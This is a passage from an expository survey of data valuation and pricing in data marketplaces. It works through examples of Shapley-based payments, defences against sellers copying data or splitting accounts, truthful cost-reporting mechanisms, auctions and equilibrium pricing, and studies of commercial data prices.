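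Copying has the same effect. Han and colleagues' formulas imply that k copies multiply the owner's Banzhaf total by (k+1)/2ᵏ, so P's total stays at 0.44 after one copy and falls to 0.33 after two. Under leave-one-out, a single copy reduces the owner's total to zero.

But most marketplaces have a fixed sum to divide, and rescaling the values to add up to that sum once again lets sellers raise their payments by copying data or splitting accounts. When A splits in two, B's raw Banzhaf value falls from 1/2 to 1/4 while A's total stays at 1/2. A's share of the sum is then 2/3, the same as under Shapley. When P copies its data once, P's share of all Banzhaf values rises from 46% to 61%. To prevent these gains, the marketplace would have to pay a fixed rate per unit of raw value and leave some of the buyer's money undistributed.

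### Payments that resist copying

Han and colleagues also design a Robust Shapley value, which reduces the weight of contributions to small sets. With three sellers, the weights become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. P and Q get 0.293 each and R gets 0.057, and P's total stays at 0.293 if P copies its data once. The values add up to 0.64, less than the model's 0.96, and rescaling them would make copying profitable again.

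In tests with neural networks on forest records and two collections of photographs, copying raised the copier's share of the total under Shapley but not under Banzhaf or Robust Shapley. Leave-one-out values varied too much with the randomness of training to show a clear pattern. Altering the copies slightly doesn't help the copier much. If an altered copy adds at most ε to any set that contains another copy, then k altered copies gain the owner at most (k+1)ε more than k exact copies.

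Banzhaf discourages P from copying P's own data, but a firm that stole R's records and sold only that copy could still profit, because it would get half of R's value of 0.07.

Agarwal and colleagues propose another approach, which reduces a seller's Shapley value according to how closely its data resembles other sellers' data. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, object that this also cuts the pay of honest sellers. If a marketplace divided each value by the number of accounts with matching data, P would no longer gain from copies, but P and Q would each get 0.22 instead of 0.443 even when both were honest.

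Ohrimenko and colleagues instead require every account to buy a model as well as supply data. Each account pays for the improvement over what its own data could achieve, so a seller who copies its data into another account pays again for a model it already has. The marketplace divides the money using Shapley values, where the score for a set of accounts is the accuracy of their joint model plus the improvement it brings to each member.

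Suppose two hospitals can each train a model that scores 0.40 on their own data, or 0.90 if they pool it. Each pays 0.50 and gets 0.50 back. If one hospital enters a second time with a copy of its data, it pays 1.00 for two identical models. The marketplace then has 1.50 to share and returns about 0.69 to the copier, who loses 0.31 to the honest hospital.

In a test on handwritten digits, one of two sellers made four copies of its data. The combined value of the original and its copies rose when the score was plain accuracy, but stayed equal to the honest seller's under the new score. The proof assumes that copies leave the model unchanged and that data becomes more useful as other data is added. The second assumption is the reverse of Han and colleagues', although Ohrimenko and colleagues note that their result doesn't strictly need it. A bigger limitation is that the design suits hospitals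 that all want the same diagnostic model, but not a company that only wants to sell its archive.

### Faithful Group Shapley and shell companies

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call splitting a dataset between accounts a "shell company attack". They prove that, for data drawn at random from one source, splitting raises the seller's total payment on average if each extra record adds less than the one before and these decreases get smaller. For example, three successive records might add 10, 6 and 4 points, so the gain falls by four points and then by two. Models typically improve in this way as they get more data.

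To fix this, they add a fifth condition, faithfulness, to versions of Shapley's four for groups of records. It requires an owner's value to stay the same however the other owners divide their data into accounts. They prove that adding up the Shapley values of each owner's records is the only method that meets all five conditions. Moving records between accounts changes neither the records' values nor their sum.

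Lee and colleagues trained an image generator on the logos of four brands, with 30 images each, and calculated each brand's share of the royalties for generated logos. They then split Google's images into two accounts, one with 20 images and one with 10, and did the same with Sprite's. When each account counted as one player, the split raised both brands' shares substantially. Google and Sprite got more than Vodafone for images generated as Vodafone logos. With Faithful Group Shapley, the split hardly changed the shares.

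Valuing every record takes a lot of computation, but the method needs only the owner's total. In a large random set, the owner's share of the records is usually close to its share of the whole dataset. Lee and colleagues therefore estimate much of the total by replacing one outside record with one of the owner's and measuring the change in the score. The number of scores they need to compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of records, rather than to its square.

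The method removes the reward for splitting by paying a seller with one account as much as they would get by splitting. If A has two records, B has one and the buyer needs all three, A gets 2/3 with a single account. A has no reason to open a second, but B is no better off than if A had split.

Faithful Group Shapley also leaves copying profitable. If one record per class is enough to train the factory model, P's 450 records are worth 0.448 in total, and so are Q's. If P uploads every record twice, P's total rises to 0.598 and Q's falls to 0.299. P doesn't need another account to do this. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before calculating the values, and say that stopping both attacks for general scores is an open problem.

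### Quotient semivalues

Burnat and Davidson build the search for duplicates into the valuation. Their quotient semivalues treat clusters of matching data, instead of accounts, as the players:

1. Compare the submitted records and link any that appear to be the same. The evidence can be identical files, a common source in the records' metadata, or numerical summaries whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
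2. Put all records connected by links, directly or through other records, into one cluster.
3. Choose what represents each cluster in training, such as a single copy of each duplicate.
4. Calculate Shapley, Banzhaf or other semivalues with the clusters as players.
5. Divide each cluster's value among the accounts that contributed to it.

If P submits its records under two names, the marketplace puts both sets in one cluster. The cluster gets 0.443, the same as P would get if it submitted honestly.

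An owner gains nothing by copying data or splitting accounts if doing so leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and if the owner's accounts together get the same share of each cluster as one honest account would. If either condition fails, the possible gain depends on how much value moves to new clusters, how much the old clusters' values change, how much extra share the accounts get within a cluster, and the error in estimating the values.

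The protection covers payments only. If the marketplace trains the buyer's final model on the raw submissions, the copies can still distort that model.

To test the method, Burnat and Davidson simulated markets with eight owners, who each had 60 records from four classes. One owner divided its data among three accounts or submitted copies through extra accounts. The table shows the manipulation gain, which is the owner's total payment after splitting or copying divided by its honest payment. A gain of 1 means the owner got no benefit.

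| Manipulation | Pay per record | Shapley of accounts | Raw Banzhaf | Quotient Shapley, similarity | Quotient Shapley, owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean split into three | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near copies | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering by similarity reduced the gain from copying from 1.74 to 0.96, the same as when the marketplace knew the true owners. It did not reduce the gain from a clean split, in which each record appears only once, because the accounts then share no similar records that could link them. Paying per record removes any gain from clean splits, but rewards copying more than Shapley does.

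Clean splits produced smaller gains than the formula for indispensable owners predicts. Splitting into two, three and four accounts gave gains of 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78, compared with 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 from the formula. In an ordinary market, the buyer can usually do without any one seller.

To catch clean splits, a marketplace needs evidence about people rather than records. This evidence can come from identity checks, shared bank details, licences or patterns of account use. Burnat and Davidson cite John Douceur's 2002 argument that nobody can stop people from creating multiple identities in a distributed system without a trusted authority or some scarce resource. Identity checks also require sellers to give up some privacy, which may deter honest ones.

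### Setting the similarity threshold

The right threshold depends on the kind of data. For news articles, a similarity threshold of 0.90 or lower removed the gain from near copies, but at 0.95 or higher the copies went undetected. For photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked. The same amount of added noise changed the articles' numerical summaries much more than the photographs', so the articles' copies looked less alike.

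Under ordinary Shapley, the gain from copying was 1.72 with articles but only 1.07 with photographs. Each seller in the photograph market held a different class, so the copier, like P without a competitor, had almost nobody to take credit from.

Burnat and Davidson propose choosing the threshold before the market opens. It must be high enough that honest sellers' data isn't matched in a simulation, and low enough to catch most near copies. For STL-10, another collection of photographs, they predicted that thresholds of 0.78 and above would work. The gain was 1.70 at 0.75, and 1.00 at 0.80 and above. This confirms where false matches stop causing harm. It doesn't show that the method defeats an attack, because copying gained nothing on STL-10 even under ordinary Shapley.

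### When honest sellers look alike

A threshold that is too low merges the data of honest sellers. They lose little if their datasets are close substitutes. Merging P and Q and dividing the cluster's value equally gives each 0.44 instead of 0.443. They lose more if their datasets look alike but contribute different information. Suppose three honest owners are all indispensable, so that each should get 1/3. If the marketplace merges two of them, their cluster gets 1/2 and each receives only 1/4, while the third owner's payment rises to 1/2. Two hospitals whose X-rays look similar but show different diseases could lose money this way. If the marketplace keeps only a few typical images from the cluster, it might also discard the ones that show one of the diseases.

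False merges can also make cheating more profitable. Suppose the marketplace has merged P and Q and pays every account in the cluster equally. If P opens two more accounts, its share of the cluster's payment rises from 1/2 to 3/4. In the simulated market, the gain from a clean split was 1.84 with clustering at a threshold of 0.85, compared with 1.60 without clustering.

Burnat and Davidson then added errors to a perfect record of who owned what. Removing 40% of the true links raised the gain from near copies only to 1.13. Falsely linking 20% of unrelated pairs raised it to 1.89, above the 1.71 the copier would have gained with no defence, and falsely linking 40% raised it to 2.46.

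Dividing a cluster's value in proportion to the number of distinct records each account contributed works better than dividing it equally. In a separate test with 20% false links, it reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38. But the marketplace then needs a rule for who owns a record that several accounts submitted, and the rule must not reward the copier.

### Overvaluation in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations, called clients, train a model together without handing over their data. To calculate Shapley values, the server that coordinates the training asks the clients to retrain on selected parts of their data. This gives clients another way to cheat, because the server can't check whether they used the parts it asked for.

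Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) show how a client can exploit this in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*. (They are a different team from the one behind Asymmetric Data Shapley.) Any linear valuation method multiplies each score by a known weight and adds the results. A client can therefore raise its own value by improving the scores that have a positive weight in it and worsening those that have a negative weight.

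Suppose one client has two blocks of data, x and y, and another has one block, z. In the first client's total Shapley value, the score for x alone has a weight of +1/6, and the score for x with z has a weight of −1/6. To raise the first score, the client secretly trains on both x and y when the server asks for x alone. To lower the second, it trains on x with wrong labels when the server asks for x with z. The server can't detect this from the final model's accuracy, because that model has already been trained honestly.

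The team tested the attack with three clients in three kinds of federated learning, in which clients held different rows, different columns or a mixture. The attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 139%, 106% and 210%. Raw Banzhaf values, which resist copying, rose by 348%, 81% and 262%, more than Shapley values in two of the three settings. Leave-one-out values rose by thousands of per cent or more, partly because the honest values were close to zero. The attack also misled a buyer choosing data. In one setting, the accuracy of a model trained on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values fell from 89.9% to 83.5% after the attack.

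The proposed defence, Truth-Shapley, calculates each client's value only from models trained on clients' complete datasets. It then applies the Shapley formula again to divide each client's value among its blocks. A client can still misreport part of its data, but this only moves value between its own blocks. Misreporting the complete dataset doesn't help either, provided the client believes its real data would give the best score. Zheng and colleagues prove that Truth-Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, efficiency and versions of Shapley's other conditions for clients and for blocks within a client. In the tests, clients gained exactly nothing from the attack, as the design guarantees.

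But Truth-Shapley treats each client as one player, so a client could still gain by entering as several shell companies. Faithful Group Shapley removes that gain by valuing individual records, but this requires scores for parts of an owner's data, which a federated client can falsify. A marketplace that holds all the data can do the retraining itself and use Faithful Group Shapley. If the data stays with its owners, Truth-Shapley is safer, but the marketplace has to verify who the clients are.

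## From value to price

A marketplace that knows its sellers and has valued their data still has to turn those values into money. The usual proposal is to divide the buyer's payment in proportion to value, and the argument for it goes like this:

1. The buyer wants data because it improves a model, and each point of improvement is worth a fixed sum.
2. A valuation method shows how much of the improvement came from each seller.
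3. The sellers already have their data, so the payment doesn't need to cover any costs.
4. The sellers are honest about their data and about anything else the marketplace asks.
5. Each seller should therefore get the same share of the money as of the improvement.

Step 2 depends on the choice of score and on who counts as a seller, as earlier sections explained. The other premises are about money and incentives, and each fails in some markets.

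### Converting accuracy into money

Agarwal and colleagues multiply the gain in accuracy by a fixed amount of money per unit of gain. If the buyer's real benefit isn't proportional to accuracy, they rescale the accuracy score.

The rescaling can change who gets paid. Suppose the factory has the same costs as before, $10,000 for a missed fault and $500 for a false alarm, and 100 of its 1,000 machines are faulty. Without a classifier, the factory treats every machine as normal.

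| Training data | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, or both | 0.90 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| R | 0.10 | $450,000 | $550,000 |
| R with P, Q, or both | 0.96 | $229,000 | $771,000 |

The Shapley values of the saving are about $697,000 for R and $37,000 each for P and Q. R's share is 90%, compared with 7.6% when the score is accuracy. A marketplace can therefore make the first premise hold by using the buyer's savings as the utility function, but the buyer then has to reveal its costs and has a reason to understate them.

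The $771,000 is also only the most the factory would pay. Shapley values add up to the whole saving, so a factory that paid them in full would gain nothing from the purchase. The proportional rule divides a payment but doesn't determine its size.

### Sellers' costs

Agarwal and colleagues assume that sellers have already collected their data, can't improve it and have no privacy concerns. These assumptions are reasonable for shops selling anonymous foot-traffic counts or a bankrupt airline selling its emails, but less so for people who write labels for a living or for R, who has to wait for machines to break.

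If the factory pays $100,000 and the marketplace divides it according to accuracy, P and Q get about $46,200 each and R gets $7,600. If R's records cost $20,000 to collect, R might sell its existing records for $7,600, but it would not collect any more. The factory also pays $92,400 for two sets of normal records when it needs only one. A marketplace that knew everyone's costs could pay R enough to keep collecting and buy normal records from whichever of P and Q was cheaper. But only the sellers know those costs, so the marketplace has to ask them.

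### Why sellers misreport their costs

Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, show that leave-one-out and Shapley payments give sellers a reason to lie when asked. In their model, each seller has a private cost factor c, and supplying data costs c × f, where f measures how much the seller supplies. The cost can include collecting the data and losing privacy. The marketplace asks every seller for its cost factor, then chooses the quantities that maximise

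total gain to buyers' models − total reported costs

A seller who reports a higher cost never sells more data and usually sells less. Exaggerating costs can still be profitable, because the payment may fall by less than the seller saves by selling less.

Suppose A and B sell interchangeable data to one buyer, whose model gains 12T − T², in thousands of dollars, from T units in total. Supplying w units costs a seller w² times its cost factor. The true cost factor is 1 for both sellers, and B reports its own honestly. If A stayed out, the marketplace would buy three units from B and the gain would be 27. A's leave-one-out payment is therefore the gain with A present, minus 27.

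| A's reported cost factor | A sells | B sells | Gain | A's payment | A's real cost | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 32.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 30.24 | 3.24 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 2.57 | 29.39 | 2.39 | 0.73 | 1.65 |

A does best by doubling its reported cost, which raises its profit by 80%. The lie is profitable because the marketplace buys more from B to replace what A no longer supplies. This keeps both the model's gain and A's payment high, but B bears the extra cost. The buyer's gain minus both sellers' real costs drops from 24 to 23.04.

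Fan and colleagues derive the general condition. When a seller slightly raises its reported cost, its profit changes by

(reported cost − true cost) × (change in own f) + sum over other sellers of (reported cost × change in their f)

When the seller reports honestly, the first part is zero, so the seller gains from lying whenever the second part isn't. The second part is also zero if there is only one seller or if the other sellers' quantities don't respond, and honesty is then best. The paper's conclusion that leave-one-out always leads to misreporting is therefore a little too strong.

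For Shapley payments, they argue only that a seller's profit depends on its own report. That doesn't prove that a seller can gain by misreporting, because the same is true of payment rules that reward honesty. The example does prove it, although the gain is tiny. With honest reports, A's Shapley payment is 16 and its profit is 12. Reporting a cost factor of about 0.93 instead of 1 raises the profit to 12.02. A gains by understating its cost because half of its Shapley value comes from what the marketplace would buy if A were the only seller, and a lower reported cost increases that amount.

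Fan and colleagues simulate one buyer, who wants to estimate an average, and three sellers with noisy estimates of their own. One seller's true cost factor is 5, but it does best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under Shapley. They calculate that these false reports make the outcome 2% and 8% less efficient, respectively. The 2% may be too low, because the formula they print for it uses a report of 6 instead of 9.

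### Payments that reward honesty

Economists have long had payment rules that remove the temptation, and Fan and colleagues adapt two of them. The Myerson rule pays a seller

reported cost × f at that report + the total of f over all higher reports

where the second term is an integral. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, pays a seller for the difference it makes to everyone else. It takes the buyers' gain minus the other sellers' costs, and subtracts what that figure would have been without the seller.

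In the example, B's cost is 4 if A takes part and 9 if A doesn't. VCG therefore pays A (32 − 4) − (27 − 9) = 10, and so does Myerson. A's profit is 6 if it reports honestly and 5.04 if it doubles its reported cost. Fan and colleagues prove that the two rules agree whenever the marketplace can choose quantities freely, and that Myerson's rule gives the smallest truthful payment that covers sellers' costs. The buyer pays 20 in total under either rule, compared with 10 under leave-one-out and 32, the model's entire gain, under Shapley.

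These payments can exceed what the data is worth to the buyer when datasets are complementary. Suppose the factory's sellers have costs of $20,000 for P, $30,000 for Q and $40,000 for R, and the marketplace buys P and R. P's seller gets $30,000, the highest cost they could have reported before the marketplace switched to Q. R has no substitute, so its seller gets $751,000. The total is $781,000 for data that saves the factory $771,000. Fan and colleagues prove that buyers never overpay like this if data has diminishing returns, but they have no solution for complementary datasets, which a marketplace that wants rare classes will often need to buy.

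So far, the marketplace has known what the data is worth to the buyer. If that is private too, Fan and colleagues prove that no payment rule can guarantee an efficient outcome in which everyone is honest, nobody loses by taking part and the marketplace doesn't run a deficit. For example, suppose one buyer values a dataset at $10,000 and one seller's cost is $4,000. To keep both honest, VCG charges the buyer the seller's cost and pays the seller the buyer's value, which leaves the marketplace $6,000 short.

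Besides using false identities, sellers can be dishonest about the data itself. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* notes that duplicated data can raise scores that don't use a validation set, such as the volume of a dataset or the information it adds. The paper proposes using a hidden validation set instead. Under some further assumptions, honest data then has the highest expected value, even when other sellers contribute to the same model.

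*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) designs payments for sellers who collect data at a cost. If the other sellers are honest, a seller does best by submitting its records truthfully, however many it has, and by collecting more until the payment for one more record no longer covers the cost of collecting it.

### Auctioning prediction gains

Agarwal and colleagues' marketplace concentrates on the buyer's honesty. The logistics company in their example can't say what each shop's data is worth to it, but it may know what a better forecast is worth. So it bids for accuracy, and the marketplace chooses the data:

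1. The marketplace sets a price per unit of accuracy before the buyer arrives.
2. The buyer submits a prediction task and a bid.
3. If the bid is at least the price, the marketplace trains a model on the full data. If not, it first adds noise or hides some of the data, and a lower bid means worse data.
4. The buyer gets the model's predictions but never sees the data.
5. The marketplace charges the buyer and divides the money among the sellers using Shapley values.

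The charge comes from another version of Myerson's rule:

charge = bid × gain at that bid − total of the gains at all lower bids

The company that values each percentage point at $1,000 could gain four points. Suppose the price is also $1,000, and the gain rises in a straight line from zero to four points as the bid rises from zero to the price. An honest bid of $1,000 costs the company $4,000 − $2,000 = $2,000, which leaves it with a benefit of $2,000. If it bids $500, it gains two points and pays $500, so its benefit falls to $1,500. Bidding more than $1,000 changes neither the gain nor the payment. If the company bids honestly and the marketplace credits three shops with two points, one point and one point, they receive $1,000, $500 and $500 of the $2,000 payment.

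The marketplace also has to find a good price. It chooses at random from a list of possible prices, giving more weight to those that would have earned more from past buyers. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, as more buyers arrive, its average revenue approaches what the best fixed price would have earned. The bound on the shortfall is about seven times smaller after 10,000 buyers than after 100.

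Charging one price for all the data keeps the computation manageable but can lose revenue. If one kind of buyer needs only the first dataset and another needs only the second, the marketplace would earn more by pricing the datasets separately. The model also does not account for how much a buyer loses when a competitor gets the same data.

Agarwal and colleagues' design gets buyers to bid honestly by assuming that sellers have no costs to report. Fan and colleagues' rules instead get sellers to report their costs honestly, by assuming that buyers' gains are known.

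### Fairshare

In *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), sellers set their own prices. Everyone can see estimates of how much each dataset would help each buyer's model. Buyers choose the datasets that give them the greatest total benefit minus price, within their budgets. Sellers arrive one at a time, and each sets the price that earns the most given how it expects buyers to respond.

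The seller's best price equals some buyer's maximum willingness to pay, which depends on what the dataset would add and on how much money the buyer has left. Suppose one buyer would pay up to $10,000 for a dataset and another up to $6,000. Charging $10,000 makes one sale, and any price between the two maximums also makes one sale but earns less. The seller chooses $6,000 because both buyers then purchase the dataset, bringing in $12,000. The valuation influences the price, but the first buyer pays $4,000 less than its maximum, while the second pays its full maximum.

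Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of valuing records in separate markets for maths problems, medical questions and physical reasoning. Three buyers each had a small language model with at most about a billion parameters, and each seller had one record. The first method gave every record the same value, and the second gave each record a random value. The third measured the record's word overlap with 200 sample questions, using a standard search method called BM25, and the fourth compared the record's gradient with the gradients of those questions. The buyers then fine-tuned their models on the records they bought.

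Valuing records by word overlap or gradients generally produced the best models, and records cost less on average with gradients than with word overlap or random values. Records were cheapest when all were valued equally, but the models were weaker. These costs are hard to compare because the valuations also determine what sellers can charge, so a method that gives most records low scores makes them cheap even if the scores are wrong.

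Zhang and colleagues also argue that buyers benefit in the long run from paying the seller's full price. In their example a dataset is worth 2 to the buyer in every round, the buyer's budget is 1, and the seller's best price is therefore 1. A buyer who bargains the price down gains more now, but an underpaid seller may leave for good. Suppose the seller stays after each round with a probability equal to the price, and the buyer counts each later round at 95% of the one before. Then the buyer's total benefit is

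(2 − price) / (1 − 0.95 × price)

This is 20 at the full price but only 7.6 at a price of 0.90.

The conclusion depends on how readily sellers leave. If an unpaid seller still had a 95% chance of staying each round, paying nothing would give the buyer 20.5, slightly more than paying in full. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an unpaid seller always leaves and that sellers react strongly to underpayment. Their simulation has two buyers, ten sellers and 100 rounds. A seller's chance of staying is proportional to the share of the full price they receive. When prices were low, all the sellers soon left. The richer buyer did best under Fairshare, while the poorer one did worse at first and better later. Annotation companies can often replace workers who leave, so a real buyer might be able to underpay for much longer.

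### Equilibrium prices

When several sellers set prices, each one's best price depends on the others'. *How to Price Data* studies when a market where buyers have budgets has an equilibrium, a set of prices that no seller wants to change. If datasets are complements, worth more together than separately, an equilibrium exists under certain assumptions and a computer can find it efficiently. If they are substitutes, an equilibrium exists only when sellers can charge different buyers different prices.

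A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows how prices can fail to settle when each seller must charge all customers the same price. Sellers P and Q each have one loyal customer and compete for a third, and every customer would pay up to $10,000. If both charge $10,000, the seller that loses the third customer can win it by charging slightly less. They keep undercutting each other until the price is about $5,000. At that price, two sales bring in no more than one sale at $10,000, so one seller gives up on the third customer and returns to $10,000, and the undercutting starts again. If P and Q can set a separate price for each customer, the loyal ones pay $10,000 and competition drives the third customer's price towards zero.

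*Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026) analyses a related case in which buyers spend their whole budgets and can buy part of a dataset. If one seller posts a price schedule that charges more for each additional part, a rival can respond with a schedule that captures more than half of all spending. Two sellers can't both have more than half, so if each can always respond this way, prices never settle.

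Ren, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *TripleWin*, calculate the prices of data and models together. A model's price covers its fixed cost and the payments for its data, plus a profit margin. Each dataset's price is a basic cost plus a Shapley share of the model's revenue:

model price = model's fixed cost + (1 + margin) × total data payments

data payment = dataset's basic cost + Shapley share × ρ × model price / (1 + margin)

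Here ρ < 1 is the share of the model price that goes back into the calculation. (The original formula averages over several buyers but gives them all the same price.) Ren and colleagues prove that repeated updating always leads to the same set of prices.

Shapley shares add up to 1, so the two formulas combine into

model price = [fixed cost + (1 + margin) × total basic costs] / (1 − ρ)

The model's price doesn't depend on its accuracy. Suppose each of the factory's sellers has a basic cost of $10,000, the model's fixed cost is $20,000, the margin is 25% and ρ is 0.8. The price is then $287,500, of which P and Q receive about $95,000 each and R about $24,000. Raising ρ to 0.9 doubles the price to $575,000. Value affects how the sellers divide the money, but the price is set by costs and the choice of ρ. The buyer can only accept or refuse it.

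### The most profitable prices

A marketplace that sets all prices itself may simply want to maximise revenue. For ordinary goods, the price at which demand equals supply can achieve this, but Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026) show in *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* that this fails badly for data. In their example, there is one dataset and n buyers. The first buyer has a budget of 2, the others have 1.9 each, and each values the dataset at exactly its budget.

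The equilibrium price is at least 2. At any lower price, the first buyer could afford more than one whole dataset, so demand would exceed supply. Only that buyer purchases, and the revenue is at most 2. But nothing stops the marketplace from giving everyone a copy. At a price of 1.9 everyone buys, and with 100 buyers the revenue is 190. (The paper gives 1.9 × (n − 1), which leaves out the first buyer.)

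With several datasets, each buyer starts with those that give the most value per dollar, and the revenue from that buyer is

the smaller of (the buyer's budget) and (the total price of all datasets worth at least their price to that buyer)

As with Fairshare, the marketplace need only consider prices that match some buyer's value. With ten buyers, each dataset has at most ten candidate prices, so three datasets give up to 1,000 combinations to check and twenty give up to 10²⁰. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that getting arbitrarily close to the best revenue is computationally hard in general. Their algorithms guarantee at least half of the best revenue when datasets arrive one at a time, and about 63% when the marketplace knows them all in advance.

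The model assumes that the values of different datasets add together, so a buyer would pay for both P's and Q's records even though the second set is useless to the factory.

### Equal revenue, unequal pay

If a marketplace recognises that P and Q are substitutes, it has to decide which to use. Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026) point out in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* that several choices can earn the same revenue but result in very different payments to sellers. Suppose the factory pays $1,000 for each 0.01 of accuracy, or $96,000 for the finished model, and the marketplace divides the money by Shapley value among the sellers whose data it uses.

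| Data used | Revenue | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and R | $96,000 | $88,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Q and R | $96,000 | $0 | $88,000 | $8,000 |
| P, Q and R | $96,000 | $44,333 | $44,333 | $7,333 |

Every division follows the Shapley formula, but the marketplace decides whether Q gets $88,000 or nothing. It could decide arbitrarily, or in favour of a seller it owns. Using all three datasets avoids the problem at no cost to the buyer, unless supplying the data is expensive. In that case, paying Q to produce records that P already has would be wasteful.

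Joseph and colleagues propose guaranteeing each seller a minimum payment and maximising revenue subject to that. Finding the best solution is NP-hard even with one type of buyer and the same minimum for every seller. When data has diminishing returns, their fast algorithm guarantees a fraction of the best revenue and the same fraction of each seller's minimum, so a seller may receive less than the minimum. The fraction shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of sellers. The marketplace also needs to know each seller's minimum, which sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Joseph and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

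### What sellers ask for

Public marketplaces use simpler pricing than any of these designs. *DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the listings of 16,147 data products from nine marketplaces, including AWS, Snowflake, Datarade and five Chinese exchanges. Of these, 6,706 were free and 4,510 required buyers to negotiate. Only 4,929, or 31%, had a definite price above zero.

| Pricing | Products | Most prices between |
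|---|---|---|
| Subscription, per year | 2,854 | $100 and $100,000 |
| One-off purchase | 1,450 | $10 and $10,000 |
| Per use | 627 | $0.01 and $100 |

*Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces* (Andrés Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris) had earlier found 4,162 products with clear prices. The median price was $1,417 a month for a subscription and $2,176 for a one-off purchase, and the most expensive product cost $500,000. Many of the cheapest were tidied versions of free public data, such as company reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

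Both teams trained models to predict a product's price from its listing, and both teams' models explained over 80% of the variation in the logarithm of price. Still, the best-scoring model in Sun and colleagues' main test had an average error of 0.805 on the log scale. If the logarithms are natural, that is a factor of about 2.2, so a typical prediction for a $10,000 product might be $4,500 or $22,000. Part of the models' accuracy also comes from using information about how the seller charges, since a year's subscription costs more than a single use.

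When Sun and colleagues trained on eight marketplaces and predicted prices on the ninth, Snowflake, a gradient-boosting model explained 74% of the variation, but its typical error grew to a factor of about 4.5. (They report a similar 74% for another model, XGBoost, but its squared error implies only about 60%.)

In Sun and colleagues' study, the product's description was the strongest predictor of both subscription prices and prices per use. The number of countries covered and the frequency of updates also helped predict subscription prices, and the number of columns helped predict prices per use. Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues found that the description and the volume of data together accounted for at least half of their models' predictive power. Volume mattered most for marketing data and less for healthcare data, where products range from lists of doctors to clinical trials. For marketing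 data, it also mattered whether buyers could follow one anonymous person's activity.

Volume was much less important in the newer study, perhaps because many listings don't state it. Sun and colleagues filled those gaps with default values, whereas the earlier team used manual checks to extract volumes from product descriptions.

Neither study measures how much a product improves a buyer's model. The prices are sellers' asking prices, before any discounts or negotiation, and a listing usually shows every buyer the same price even though their gains differ. Predicting price from volume would put a higher price on P's 450 records than on R's 100, although the factory's savings depend mostly on R. The listing features also don't include label accuracy or class balance, both of which can determine whether data helps a classifier at all. Sun and colleagues collected 255 free samples, and researchers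 could train models on them to test whether the more expensive products help more. However, all the samples come from Datarade, so the results might not apply to other marketplaces.

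## Which data a buyer ends up purchasing

A buyer with a limited budget has to choose between sellers, so it needs to know what each dataset would add to the data it already has. Most valuation methods instead divide credit for a model trained on all the data, so the dataset with the most value for the money may not be the best one to buy next.

### Spending a budget of 900

Suppose every record in the three-seller market costs 1 and the factory has 900 to spend. P and Q ask 450 each and R asks 100. The buyer ranks the sellers by Shapley value per unit of money:

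P and Q: 0.443 / 450 = 0.00099

R: 0.073 / 100 = 0.00073

The buyer purchases P's and Q's data and has nothing left for R's.

| Purchase | Cost | Accuracy | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 900 | 0.90 | 0% |
| P and R | 550 | 0.96 | 78% |

It is a mistake to assume that the values of any set of sellers add up to the value of their combined data. P and Q are substitutes, and each one's value of 0.443 includes credit for the orders in which its data is added before the other's. That is reasonable when dividing a payment, since neither deserves less than the other. But a buyer who already has P's data and then buys Q's pays twice for the same contribution.

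The remedy is to recalculate the Shapley values after every purchase, treating the data the buyer already owns as present from the start. The buyer still purchases P's data first. Q's Shapley value then falls to 0 and R's is 0.06, so the buyer purchases R's data next and stops with 350 unspent. Recalculating requires no extra training in a market this small, because the original eight scores are enough.

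Balanced accuracy would also have led to the right purchase, since it gives R a value of 0.42 for only 100 records. But ranking the sellers only once can still fail with this measure. Suppose five sellers offer interchangeable sets of 100 faulty records. Each set has a Shapley value of 0.093, or 0.00093 per record, while P and Q have 0.207 each, or 0.00046 per record. The buyer purchases all five sets for 500 and can't afford P's or Q's data with the remaining 400, so the resulting model classifies every machine as faulty.

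A simpler approach is to buy the dataset with the highest marginal contribution per unit of money at each step. This works in the original market but can fail when datasets are useful only in combination. If a model trained on one class is useless, no seller's data adds anything to an empty collection, so the buyer never makes a first purchase. Shapley values avoid this problem because they also count contributions to larger sets. R's Shapley value is 0.64 and P's is 0.16, so the buyer purchases R's data and then P's.

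*The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) argues that valuation methods lack three things needed for a purchase decision: a penalty for redundancy with data the buyer owns, an adjustment for cost, and a test of statistical significance. The first criticism applies to values calculated once, but recalculating them from the buyer's current data penalises redundancy. A significance test could lead buyers to reject useful data on rare classes. With only 100 validation machines, R's gain of 0.06 would come from about eight extra faults caught and two extra false alarms. That difference would fail a conventional test at the 5% level, even though R's data is what the buyer needs.

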